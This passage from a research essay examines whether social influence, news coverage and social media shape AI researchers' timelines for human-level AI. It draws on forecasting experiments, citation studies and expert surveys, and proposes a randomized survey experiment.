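In the star networks, the group average moved toward the guess of the person in the center. When that person's first guess was on the same side of the group average as the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%. When it was on the opposite side, the error rose by 19%. The central person could therefore help even with a guess less accurate than the group average. For example, if the truth is 100 and the average is 90, a guess of 120 still pulls the average in the right direction. Over all the trials, the star networks did not become reliably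 more or less accurate.

Becker argues, using simulations based on the Zurich data, that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement like the one in the even networks. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that whether influence helps depends on the combination of how centralized the network is and how the first guesses are distributed.

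This could matter for AI timelines because researchers' dates for HLMI are probably skewed. The dates can't be in the past, but some may be centuries away, which would pull the average later than most of them. Moving toward the average would make most researchers' timelines longer, which would improve their accuracy only if most researchers had been expecting HLMI too soon.

### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

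Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who were already making real forecasts. They worked with Estimize, a website for company earnings forecasts whose users include financial analysts, students and people from many industries. Users post forecasts one after another, and at the time they could normally look at earlier forecasts and the current average before posting their own.

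In 2015, for a random selection of companies, Estimize hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had posted a blind forecast of their own. These users could always see the average forecast from Wall Street. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that a different user, who could see everything, had posted within 24 hours. This gave them 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

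The users who could see others' forecasts were individually slightly more accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share. But in 62 of the 103 cases, the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth than the average of the non-blind forecasts.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents a share, and private information leads Ana to expect 76 cents, Ben 100 and Chloe 124. If they post their forecasts without seeing each other's, the forecasts are off by 16 cents on average, but the average of the three is exactly right.

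Now suppose they post in turn, and each moves halfway from their own figure to the average of the forecasts already on the page.

1. Ana goes first and posts 76.
2. Ben sees 76 and posts 88.
3. Chloe sees an average of 82 and posts 103.

Their forecasts are now off by only 13 cents on average, but the average forecast is 89 cents, 11 cents too low. Ana's error has spread to the other two forecasts, and Chloe has discarded half of the private information that would have canceled it.

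The identity from the Zurich debate gives the same result. The average squared error of the individuals fell from 384 to 243, but diversity fell further, from 384 to 122, so the squared error of the average rose from 0 to 121. Forecasters on Estimize who could see others' estimates were also individually more accurate but less diverse, and the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

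When people saw others' estimates may explain much of the contrast with the even networks. Becker and colleagues had everyone commit to a private guess before the exchange began, so no one's first guess could influence anyone else's. On Estimize, the first forecasts could influence all the later ones, which is also how an information cascade begins. AI researchers are probably more like the Estimize users in this respect, since few of them will have worked out a date before hearing anyone else's.

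The Estimize result is less decisive than it first appears. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for the 62 wins, but if each of the 103 cases were a fair coin toss, 62 or more wins would happen about 2% of the time. Some of the differences were also tiny. In a pilot covering 13 companies, the blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had seen other users' forecasts. The average of their original forecasts was more accurate than the average of their revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. For Facebook, the average was off by 2.27 cents a share before the revisions and 2.36 cents after. For the drug company Gilead, one of the two where revision helped, it reduced the error by almost 3 cents. Revision made practically no difference to the total error across all 13 companies.

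Estimize made blind forecasting standard in November 2015 because of the experiment's results. In the following year, its average estimate was more accurate than Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment. This supports the same conclusion as the randomized comparison, but it is weaker evidence because other things may have changed in the meantime.

Da and Huang also looked at influential users, such as those whose forecasts other people viewed most. These users were no more accurate than the rest, but when they posted a forecast above or below the current average, the final average tended to move in their direction. The site could therefore behave somewhat like one of Becker's star networks.

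### Months of argument about existential risk

The people in these experiments saw only numbers and had little reason to defend their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran something closer to a real debate. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June through October and asked about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

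The participants exchanged millions of words but did not converge. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) calls this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament raised. In theory, reasonable people who trust each other's judgment should move closer as they learn each other's views. The experts and superforecasters apparently either did not trust each other's judgment enough or thought they had already accounted for the other side's arguments.

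The institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It asked 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century to work out together why. Neither the concerned nor the skeptical participants changed their views much. Lack of information did not seem to be the main reason for their disagreement. They disagreed more about the distant future than about the next few years, and they also disagreed about which side should bear the burden of proof.

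These results are evidence that experts' opinions on AI don't simply follow whatever they have heard most recently. Months of organized argument did not bring the two groups together, so a single magazine article is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has thought hard about the subject. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

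But there are three reasons not to conclude that AI researchers' timelines are hard to influence. First, tournament participants had to state and explain their forecasts, while few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI, and people without a settled view should be easier to influence. Second, participants heard capable people argue both sides, so the opposing pressures may have partly canceled out, whereas a year of enthusiastic or gloomy headlines pushes people mostly in one direction. Third, the tournament measured only how much participants changed their views after it began, not how much their teachers, colleagues and reading had already shaped those views.

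The tournament was also about the danger of powerful AI rather than its timing, and a person can change their estimate of when it will arrive without changing their estimate of how dangerous it will be. The tournament is therefore better evidence that explicit persuasion has little effect on people who have already thought carefully about a question than that timelines are independent of outside influence.

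### The missing experiment on AI timelines

No published experiment seems to have randomly given AI researchers news stories or other people's forecasts and then asked for their timelines. A related survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked AI researchers when an AI system with subjective experience will exist and what they thought other AI researchers would say. In one version of the question, 269 researchers guessed the probability that their colleagues would give for 2034. The median guess was 50%, but the colleagues' median answer was 25%. In another version, researchers guessed the year by which their colleagues would give a 50% chance, and the median guess, 2050, was correct.

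Researchers may therefore misjudge what their field believes, depending on how they think about it. Those who adjust toward what they see as the consensus could move toward an opinion that most of their colleagues do not hold.

A future ESPAI survey could measure this adjustment with little extra work. In the 2023 survey, one answer format gave 2040 as the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the other gave 2057. Both are real results, so the organizers could show respondents either date without deceiving them.

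1. They would tell a random third of the respondents that a large group of AI researchers gave HLMI an even chance by 2040. They would tell another third the same thing with 2057, and tell the rest nothing.
2. Everyone would then give their own date, in the same answer format.
3. The organizers would compare the average answers of the first two groups. If these differed by 3.4 years, a fifth of the 17-year gap, respondents would on average be giving the stated opinion about a fifth of the weight in their answers.

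Respondents would be assigned at random to see one of the two dates, so a difference between the groups would be an effect of others' opinions and not of shared evidence about progress in AI. Comparing each group with the third group, which saw no date, would show whether early dates influence respondents more than late ones.

If the answers had a standard deviation of 20 years, an experiment would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-year difference at the 5% significance level. Three groups would need about 1,630 people in total, slightly fewer than the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023.

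People's estimates also shift toward numbers they have just seen, even irrelevant ones. Experimenters could show a fourth group an unrelated year, such as the year a bridge is due to open, to measure how much of the effect comes from this. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether any of the effect lasts.

A second experiment could separate the effect of the facts in press coverage from the effect of its tone. One group would see a new AI result in a plain table, a second would read an excited article about it, a third would read a skeptical article, and a control group would not be told about it. Comparing the table group with the control group would show the effect of the evidence, and comparing the two article groups would show the effect of tone. If the organizers also asked for forecasts of AI test results due within a year, they could check whether reading the articles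 improved individual forecasts but made the average less accurate, as happened on Estimize. A single article cannot reproduce the effect of years of reading, so even a clear null result would not rule out media influence.

### Learning whom to trust

The most important difference between these experiments and forecasting AI timelines is feedback. An Estimize user who follows a bad analyst will find out when the company publishes its earnings, and can follow someone else next time. People who guess the calories in a meal have probably read many food labels, and may have a fair idea of how good their guesses are. This could be why the more accurate people in Becker's networks changed their estimates less. Nobody has seen HLMI arrive, so a researcher who keeps an estimate of 2045 after seeing others' estimates might be well informed or merely stubborn.

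The difference could reverse the benefit of exchanging estimates. In the candy example, if Chloe, who had the worst guess, had moved only a fifth of the way, and Ana, who had the best, had moved four-fifths, the group's average would have risen from 140 to 149, further from the true 100. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding would be even stronger on questions without a known answer. The persuasion tournament suggests that this isn't true of everyone, but its participants were unusually committed to forecasting.

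In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for such questions partly because feedback on accuracy is slow. A partial remedy is to find earlier events that bear on the distant one. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to map out forecasting questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. Similar questions about timelines would let researchers learn within a few years whose judgment of AI progress deserves weight.

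That would help only if people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to test part of this by comparing its participants' short-run accuracy with their accuracy on questions about 2030, once those questions resolve.

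## Evidence that press and social media coverage changes what scientists do

Press coverage can influence AI researchers' timelines only if it reaches them. Specialists might seem hard to reach, since they can read the original papers and know how often journalists get details wrong. Most studies of whether coverage reaches scientists count citations, or references to earlier papers, because they publicly record which work scientists noticed and used.

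Papers that appear in the news receive more citations than other papers, but this alone is weak evidence that coverage causes citations, because journalists try to pick important work. According to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), both news outlets and social media favor papers that go on to have unusual influence, even when the coverage appears in the year of publication. Coverage might cause the extra citations (the publicity hypothesis) or merely mark out papers that would have received them anyway (the earmark hypothesis).

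### The 1978 newspaper strike

A strike at the New York Times let David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues test the two explanations against each other. Their study, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, examined articles from the same journal. They chose it because the Times gave it far more attention than any other scientific journal, according to a UCSD press release (1991).

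Phillips and colleagues began with 1979, a normal year. They compared articles that the Times had covered with articles of the same category, in the same issue, that it had not. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year after publication, and continued to receive more in each of the ten years the team followed.

Comparing articles within an issue controls for the journal and for how long the articles have had to collect citations, but not for their importance. The strike helps with this because Times reporters kept choosing journal articles and writing about them from August to November 1978, while the newspaper printed only a reduced edition for the record and sold no copies to the public.

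Phillips and colleagues found that medical articles the Times covered during a strike, in an edition that was never sold, received no more citations than articles it had passed over. Suppose an ordinary article receives 100 citations in its first year and one covered in the Times receives 173. If the gap existed only because reporters chose better articles, the ones they chose during the strike should also have received about 173. If publicity caused the whole gap, those articles should have received about 100, which matches the finding. The strike had nothing to do with the quality of that autumn's medical research.

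In *Research on Reporting*, Dunwoody describes two further checks. The gap persisted after the team reduced the effect of articles with very many or very few citations. It grew to 92.7% when they counted only citations in five leading journals, including *Nature* and the *Lancet*, so citations by obscure authors did not explain it.

The main weakness is the small strike sample. The strike lasted 12 weeks and the journal is weekly, so all the articles came from about a dozen issues. The team could easily have missed a moderate earmark effect in a sample that small. *How open science helps researchers succeed*, a 2016 review, describes the study as small and the evidence for a citation advantage as tentative. The design also cannot isolate the effect of the Times, because other media often follow it in choosing stories, so the strike may have reduced their coverage too.

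It is less clear why the coverage had an effect. Phillips suggested that some scientists learned of an article only through the Times, while readers of both publications saw it twice. Dunwoody concludes that scientists take coverage in a prestigious newspaper as a sign that work is important, even in their own specialty. Either would raise citations, but researchers who adopt the newspaper's opinion of a paper add less to an average of researchers' views than those who discover the paper through the press and judge it for themselves.

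Dunwoody gives an example of borrowed judgment from the 1970s, when the Times reported on a conference paper by the sociologist Laurel Richardson Walum. The coverage brought Walum more requests for information from other sociologists than from journalists, and the project attracted more attention within sociology than her more important work. Scientists may not notice such influence in themselves. In a 1970 survey, physicians in North Carolina said they paid little attention to media stories about their own specialties.

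### Later tests of publicity

Fanelli (2012), in *Any publicity is better than none*, looked for the same effect without relying on a strike. He compared papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that British or Italian newspapers had covered with a random sample of papers they had not. Most scientists can read English, but few outside Italy read Italian. If publicity matters, British coverage should bring more citations than Italian coverage, even if journalists in both countries choose equally good papers.

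Papers covered by British newspapers averaged 38 citations, compared with 23 for those covered by Italian newspapers and 20 for those covered by neither. The Italian advantage was not statistically significant. Fanelli reports a British advantage of 63% after adjusting for field, year and other factors, but this figure seems to come from misreading a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 88%.

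Journalists in the two countries chose papers from similar fields, which suggests they used similar standards. But this is weaker evidence than the strike, because British journalists might have been better at spotting important papers within each field. Fanelli also found that papers in Italian newspapers got a larger share of their citations from authors in Italy, and argued that only local publicity could plausibly explain this. But Italian newspapers favored research with Italian co-authors, and Italian scientists may cite their compatriots more often regardless of publicity. Fanelli excluded self-citations but did not adjust for nationality in the model.

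A cleaner test comes from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. Papers at the top of its lists of new submissions receive more citations, but authors also time their best submissions to land there. Manolis Antonoyiannakis's *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (2021) describes how a researcher named Dietrich separated the effect of visibility from that of self-promotion by looking at papers that had reached the top by accident. Both contributed to the extra citations. A paper's place in a list can apparently affect how often experts cite it, even though that place isn't a measure of its quality.

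Coverage might also affect what scientists study. *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals* reports that in over half of cases, journals published more articles on similar topics after a paper received heavy media attention. This is only a correlation, and journalists may notice topics that are already becoming popular.

### Two Twitter accounts and the AI literature

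Leading AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year, more than anyone can read, so many researchers rely on social media to find the ones that matter. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two people who share new AI papers with large audiences on Twitter (now X): Aran Komatsuzaki and someone who posts as AK. Their paper, *Position*, first circulated as *Tweets to Citations*.

The team compared the papers they shared with similar papers they did not.

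1. They collected papers that either account had posted between December 2018 and October 2023.
2. For each one, they looked for papers from the same venue and year, with a similar number of authors and authors with similar citation records.
3. From these, they chose papers on the closest topic, using software that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare them.

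This produced matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's. AK's papers had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, and Komatsuzaki's had a median of 31, compared with 12 for theirs.

Half of the accounts' posts appeared within a day of the paper's release and 95% within a week, so the accounts were not just picking papers that had already become popular. They also did not seem to pick papers that reviewers liked better. The team found conference review scores for both papers in 939 of the 7,222 distinct pairs, and the scores did not differ significantly.

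Weissburg and colleagues also used the review scores to correct for qualities that the matching had missed. A later tweet shouldn't affect a review score, so any advantage shared papers have in scores must come from something else. The team subtracted this advantage from the shared papers' advantage in citations. For example, suppose 60% of shared papers and 40% of matched papers are in the top half by citations, while 53% and 50% are in the top half by review score. The estimated effect of sharing is then 20 − 3 = 17 percentage points.

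In the real data, before this correction, sharing was associated with a chance of being in the top half by citations that was 19 percentage points higher, and a chance of being in the top tenth that was 9 points higher. The correction reduced the estimates, but they all remained significantly above zero.

The correction works only if hidden qualities affect review scores and citations equally, which seems doubtful. A paper that releases useful software may get ordinary reviews but hundreds of citations from people who use it. If AK is good at spotting such papers, the method will attribute citations to the tweet that were really due to the software. Matching also cannot separate the effect of a tweet from that of other publicity, such as a company's announcement on the same day.

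A randomized trial avoids these problems because chance decides which papers get the publicity. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials in other fields, by Tonia and colleagues (2016) and Branch and colleagues (2023), which found no significant effect of tweets on citations. In the second, well-known science communicators in the life sciences tweeted randomly chosen papers, and downloads of those papers rose. Weissburg and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much more active on Twitter and that their field moves faster. This is plausible, and the results of the trials and the AI study may each hold in their own fields, but the size of the effect in AI remains uncertain.

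If the effect is real, a few people help choose what much of the field reads. The two accounts also overlap, since AK posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared. Researchers who have never discussed timelines with each other could therefore base their estimates on much the same reading.

### AI scientists' news habits and their attitudes

Citations cannot show what researchers believe. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) surveyed scientists at US institutions who had published on AI. It ran in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 2,352 people answered most of it, a response rate of 8%. Bao analyzed 2,199 of them, excluding people in the arts and humanities and those who said their work was unrelated to AI.

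Respondents rated the likelihood of various benefits and risks of AI from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The benefits included better health and a stronger economy, and the risks included greater inequality and job losses from automation. Bao tested whether these ratings correlated with news habits, political views and two attitudes toward science. One of these attitudes was deference to scientific authority, meaning agreement that scientists know best what is good for the public, which is different from adopting another researcher's forecast.

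| Characteristic | Perceived risks | Perceived benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to political news | 0.16 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Attention to science news | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Economic conservatism | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Social conservatism | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Deference to scientific authority | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Belief that science is the best way to know the world | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.22 |

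The numbers are standardized coefficients, so 0.16 means that researchers whose attention to political news was one standard deviation above average rated the risks 0.16 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for the other characteristics as well as age, gender and field. This difference is small. Going from no attention to political news to the most the survey allowed was associated with a rise of about 0.8 points on the seven-point risk scale. With both kinds of news habits included, Bao could explain 3.5 percentage points more of the variation in risk ratings and 0.3 points more of the variation in benefit ratings.

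The largest group of researchers, about 41% of respondents, expected both high risks and high benefits and paid about equal attention to political and science news. Respondents who paid less attention to political news were more likely to expect high benefits and low risks, but those who followed the news closely were not simply more pessimistic.

The survey questioned researchers only once, so it cannot show whether political news made some of them worry about AI or whether those who already worried about inequality and civil liberties followed politics more closely. The results do show that AI scientists' opinions of AI, like other people's, vary with their values and not only with their technical knowledge.

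None of the questions were about when AI would have these effects. A researcher who is certain that AI will displace workers could expect this to happen in 2030 or in 2090. Someone who thinks AI will soon be powerful may rate both its risks and benefits highly, but so may someone who expects large effects from existing systems. The coefficients therefore don't show whether people who follow the news have earlier or later timelines.

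### News and inflation forecasts

Economists have better data on forecasts, because households and professional forecasters regularly tell survey-takers what inflation they expect. Christopher Carroll used such data in *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters* (2003). In his model, most people do not work out a forecast of their own. Now and then they come across a news report that reflects what professionals expect and adopt that forecast, and otherwise they keep their old one. If a fraction λ of households update in this way each quarter, then

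average household forecast = λ × (current professional forecast) + (1 − λ) × (last quarter's average household forecast).

Carroll estimated that in the United States, the average household inflation forecast closes about 27% of its gap with the professional forecast each quarter (λ ≈ 0.27). At that rate, if professionals raised their forecast from 2% to 4% and kept it there, the average household forecast would rise from 2% to about 2.5% after one quarter and 3.4% after a year. Household forecasts also came closer to professional ones when newspapers ran more stories about inflation.

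In this model, news coverage improves the public's forecasts because it spreads professional forecasts, which are more accurate. But a thousand households that have adopted the professional forecast provide no independent evidence for it, just as the followers in Goldman's argument provide none for their guru's views.

Michael Lamla and Thomas Maag studied inflation forecasts by German households and professionals in *The Role of Media for Inflation Forecast Disagreement of Households and Professional Forecasters* (2012). The tone of news stories affected how much households' forecasts differed, but the number of stories did not. Disagreement among professionals did not depend on media coverage.

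This suggests, but does not prove, that the news affects specialists less than it affects the public. If coverage raised every specialist's forecast by the same amount, their disagreement would not change, so the result is evidence only against coverage making their forecasts converge or diverge.

AI researchers may also be more easily swayed by the news than economic forecasters, who forecast for a living and soon learn how far off they were. In predicting HLMI, an expert in computer vision may be more like Carroll's households than like the professional forecasters. The news also cannot improve researchers' timelines the way it improved household forecasts unless someone has better timelines for journalists to report.

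### From citations to timelines

The strike study and the work on Twitter make it likely that coverage affects which papers specialists notice and cite. For coverage to affect timelines, a researcher who found a paper through AK's account would also have to change their mind about how fast AI is progressing, and then revise a date that may be decades away. Nobody has measured either step, and much of the effect could be lost at either one.

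Coverage could still shift timelines without passing on anyone's opinion. Suppose half of all new AI papers report rapid progress and half report obstacles, but a popular account shares eight papers about progress for every two about obstacles. Everything its followers learn will be true, but those who forget how the account selects papers will think AI is advancing faster than it is. Because they all see the same selection, they will tend to make the same error. An account that mostly shared embarrassing failures would push timelines later in the same way. Weissburg and colleagues examined the countries and genders of the authors whose papers the two accounts shared, but not whether the papers were hopeful or discouraging about progress.

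Bao's results allow a rough estimate of how large a direct link between news habits and timelines might be. If attention to political news were as strongly related to HLMI dates as it is to risk ratings, and the dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, researchers one standard deviation above average in attention would give dates about three years earlier or later than average. However, this kind of comparison can detect only influence that differs from person to person. Researchers who never read the news may still hear it from colleagues, and a mood that affected everyone equally would shift the field's average without creating any difference between those who follow the news and those who do not.

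## What AI researchers report about the basis of their views

No published survey of AI researchers seems to include a direct question about how much of their timelines comes from their own work and how much from the news or colleagues. The nearest evidence is their answers to questions about how much they have thought about the subject, what they believe their colleagues think, and what they make of the public excitement about AI. People often misjudge what has influenced them, so it also helps to look at how researchers' answers change with the wording of a question.

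### How much thought lies behind a date

Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so most of the dates came from people without a major interest in the question. When asked about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose "a great deal". The lower answers to that second question mentioned conversation and occasional reading, so people who chose them had probably learned much of what they knew about the subject from others.

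The other 90% or so will include people who chose "a lot" when asked how much they had thought about these subjects. Grace and colleagues do not give the full distribution of answers to either question. One of their tables lists 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about social impacts and 621 who had thought "very little" or "a little". These numbers suggest a fairly thoughtful group, but the table seems to contain an error. It shows that only 41% of those who had thought more gave an extremely good outcome a chance above 10%. Another table in the paper gives their median answer as 15%, which would mean that at least half of them answered above 10%.

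Respondents also had little time to think during the survey itself. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) came directly after the welcome page, where the organizers asked for respondents' "current best guesses". They expected the whole seven-part survey to take about 15 minutes.

Respondents could then write down which considerations were important to their answer. These comments may be the most direct record of where the dates came from, and there are probably many. Grace (2017) mentioned in *Some survey results!* that the spreadsheet for the 2016 survey had 344 columns, more than half of them for written answers. Someone could count how many respondents mention a new model, a trend in their own field, a news story or a colleague. The paper on the 2023 survey includes no such count.

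A researcher who has never thought about HLMI may still know how fast their own area has been moving. ESPAI respondents report how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level ability it has covered in that time. Suppose Ana has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance. At the same pace, it would need another 20 years. In 2023, the median of these projections was 19 years, not far from the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI.

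This is the survey's best evidence that the HLMI dates have some basis in personal experience, but it is weak. General optimism about AI could have affected both answers, and the median respondent had worked in their area for only five years. The same projections are also far from the combined FAOL answer of 93 years. It would be more informative to check whether researchers who report slow progress in their own area also give later dates for HLMI. If they do, the dates contain private knowledge that makes them worth averaging.

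### When the wording changes the date

In 2023, ESPAI respondents who filled in probabilities put HLMI 17 years later than those who filled in years. People with settled opinions about HLMI should give much the same forecast in either format, so the gap suggests that respondents' opinions were not settled.

If everyone had a settled opinion, the median answers in the two formats would have to match, even if people disagreed with one another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe firmly believe that HLMI has a 50% chance of existing by 2040, 2050 and 2060 respectively. Their median date is 2050. If asked instead for the probability of HLMI by 2050, Ana will say more than 50%, Ben 50% and Chloe less, so the median is 50%.

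The 17-year gap comes from averaged curves, so curve fitting may explain part of it. But AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the plain median answers, and many of these are inconsistent too.

| When machines could replace or match | Years until a 50% chance | Probability within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
| Retail salespeople | 13.5 | 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 |
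| Surgeons | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
| Humans at every task (HLMI) | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researchers | 50 | 10% within 50 years |

Answers in the two formats agree on when truck drivers have an even chance of being replaceable, but differ by a few years for retail salespeople and by 20 years for surgeons. One group thought AI researchers had an even chance of being replaceable in 50 years, while the other put the chance at only 10%. The format mattered most for distant milestones, where people are least likely to already have an opinion.

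Respondents who had a ready opinion may still not have formed it independently. Self-driving vehicles were constantly in the news in 2016, and respondents may have agreed on a ten-year forecast for truck drivers partly because they had read the same articles.

The gap of about 70 years between HLMI and FAOL is even larger, but it is harder to interpret because the two questions differ in several ways. HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may not see the two as closely connected. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to give dates for four specific occupations, then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and give a date for it.

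This last difference could matter a great deal. In 2016, the median respondent put an even chance of automating their chosen last occupation 100 years away, and then put FAOL 90 years away. The answers are close, which suggests that many people based the second on the first. (They are also slightly inconsistent, since machines cannot take over every occupation before they take over the last one.)

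The 2016 answers fit the theory that people without a settled opinion form one on the spot from whatever is on their minds. If a question about a difficult job can make researchers' predicted dates decades later, a year of headlines could presumably shift them too, earlier if the headlines are about ChatGPT and later if they are about a bubble.

However, what is on a researcher's mind need not come from the press. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in science (77) and health care (56). Many apparently thought first of work like their own. Thinking about the hardest job to automate is also a sensible way to estimate when machines could do every job, so respondents to the FAOL question may have reasoned more carefully than respondents to the HLMI question.

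Grace reports that AI Impacts had earlier found the same format effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. People may give more cautious answers when asked for probabilities than when asked for years, whatever the subject.

The absence of a format effect also doesn't prove that opinions are settled. Dreksler and colleagues used two formats in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, their survey about when AI systems will have experiences of their own, and found no significant difference between the formats after fitting curves to the answers. But it would be strange if people had firmer opinions about machine consciousness than about machine ability.

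Framing effects therefore show that many researchers have no fixed date to report, which leaves room for outside influence but does not show that any took place. ESPAI's data could show whether the format gap is much smaller among people who have thought a lot about HLMI. If it is, their dates are probably more stable and may be less affected by a passing mood.

### What researchers believe their colleagues think

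Researchers can follow the opinion of their field only if they have some idea what it is. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Of these, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

In 2016, more than half of the researchers who were asked how much their forecasts differed from other researchers' said "not much". Grace concluded that researchers did not seem to realize how much their forecasts varied. She is probably right, although "not much" is vague and some people in any group must be close to the middle. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 survey, even two people within the middle half of respondents could be 59 percentage points apart on the chance of full automation by 2048.

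Someone who mistakenly thinks that colleagues share their view has no reason to move toward them, so the 44% who said they did not disagree much may have felt little pressure to conform. But people who had picked up their timelines from colleagues would give the same answer, and they would be correct. Answers to this question don't show which group a respondent belongs to.

Surveys that ask people to predict their colleagues' answers are more revealing. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, by Julian Michael and colleagues, did this with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Its main analysis used answers from 327 people, about 5% of the researchers it was meant to represent. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve the important problems in their field,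 and underestimated how many thought that ideas from linguistics would matter.

AI researchers overestimated the probability their colleagues would give to AI having subjective experience by 2034, but correctly guessed the year their colleagues would give. Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern among US adults who predicted other adults' answers.

In both surveys, when researchers misjudged their field's views on AI's prospects, they thought it more bullish than it was, possibly because they hear most often from its most confident members. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that public debate amplifies a few technology leaders and prominent scientists. Researchers who assume these people are typical will believe in a consensus that doesn't exist.

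If the same happens with HLMI, it could have a modest effect on the average estimate. Suppose researchers think the typical colleague expects HLMI ten years sooner than that colleague actually does, and each moves their own estimate a fifth of the way toward that mistaken date. The average would then be two years earlier than it would have been without this influence. If skeptics were the most vocal and researchers erred by ten years in the other direction, the average would be two years later. Neither survey asked about HLMI, so nobody knows whether researchers misjudge their colleagues' dates, or in which direction.

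### What researchers make of hype

Many AI researchers say that the public overestimates what AI can do. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks led for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gives survey figures on this view. The association surveyed 475 people, and 36% of them (about 170) chose to answer the questions on this theme.

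When asked whether they agreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development", 47% of respondents disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed. When asked next "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", 74% agreed that hype was driving the directions of research, 12% said that theoretical research was suffering and 4% said that fewer students were interested in academic research.

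The chapter adds these up and reports that 90% think the mismatch is hindering research. That figure deserves some caution, because the question assumed that the mismatch existed and did harm. Respondents had also chosen the theme themselves, as the chapter acknowledges. If nobody who skipped it shared the concern about research directions, the 74% would fall to 27% of everyone surveyed, which is still a substantial minority.

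In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, using an open question that didn't suggest hype as an answer. Hype was the main worry of 5.1%, and 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). Most researchers may well agree that AI is overhyped, even though few consider hype the biggest problem.

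When researchers describe the public's mistakes about AI, they mostly say that people expect too much too soon. In the 2016 ESPAI, 74 respondents described what they saw as the most important misunderstandings behind concerns about AI. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress, and ten said that people overestimate what AI can already do. Only two said that people think strong AI is further away than it is. Seven blamed the influence of fiction and five blamed poor reporting.

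Hype may still influence researchers' own timelines. Communication researchers use the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to think that the media sway others more than themselves. A researcher can dismiss an exaggerated headline and still come away with the impression that AI is advancing quickly. The AAAI respondents who said that hype was driving research directions were describing an effect on their own profession, since researchers choose what to work on.

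Two survey results give some evidence that researchers do not simply repeat what they read. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, at a time when several leading companies were investing heavily in scaling. In the London survey, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, although O'Donovan and colleagues describe it as prominent in the media and in policy. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone can take existential risk seriously and still worry more about misuse.

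Researchers can also make errors by resisting hype. Suppose the evidence available to a group of researchers points to 2045, but they add ten years because they think press coverage is exaggerated. Their average forecast is now 2055, so the press has influenced it even though they distrusted the coverage. If many researchers correct for hype like this, they will share an error that makes their dates too late. Todd's finding that AI experts mostly expected too little progress would fit this explanation, but it would also fit many others.

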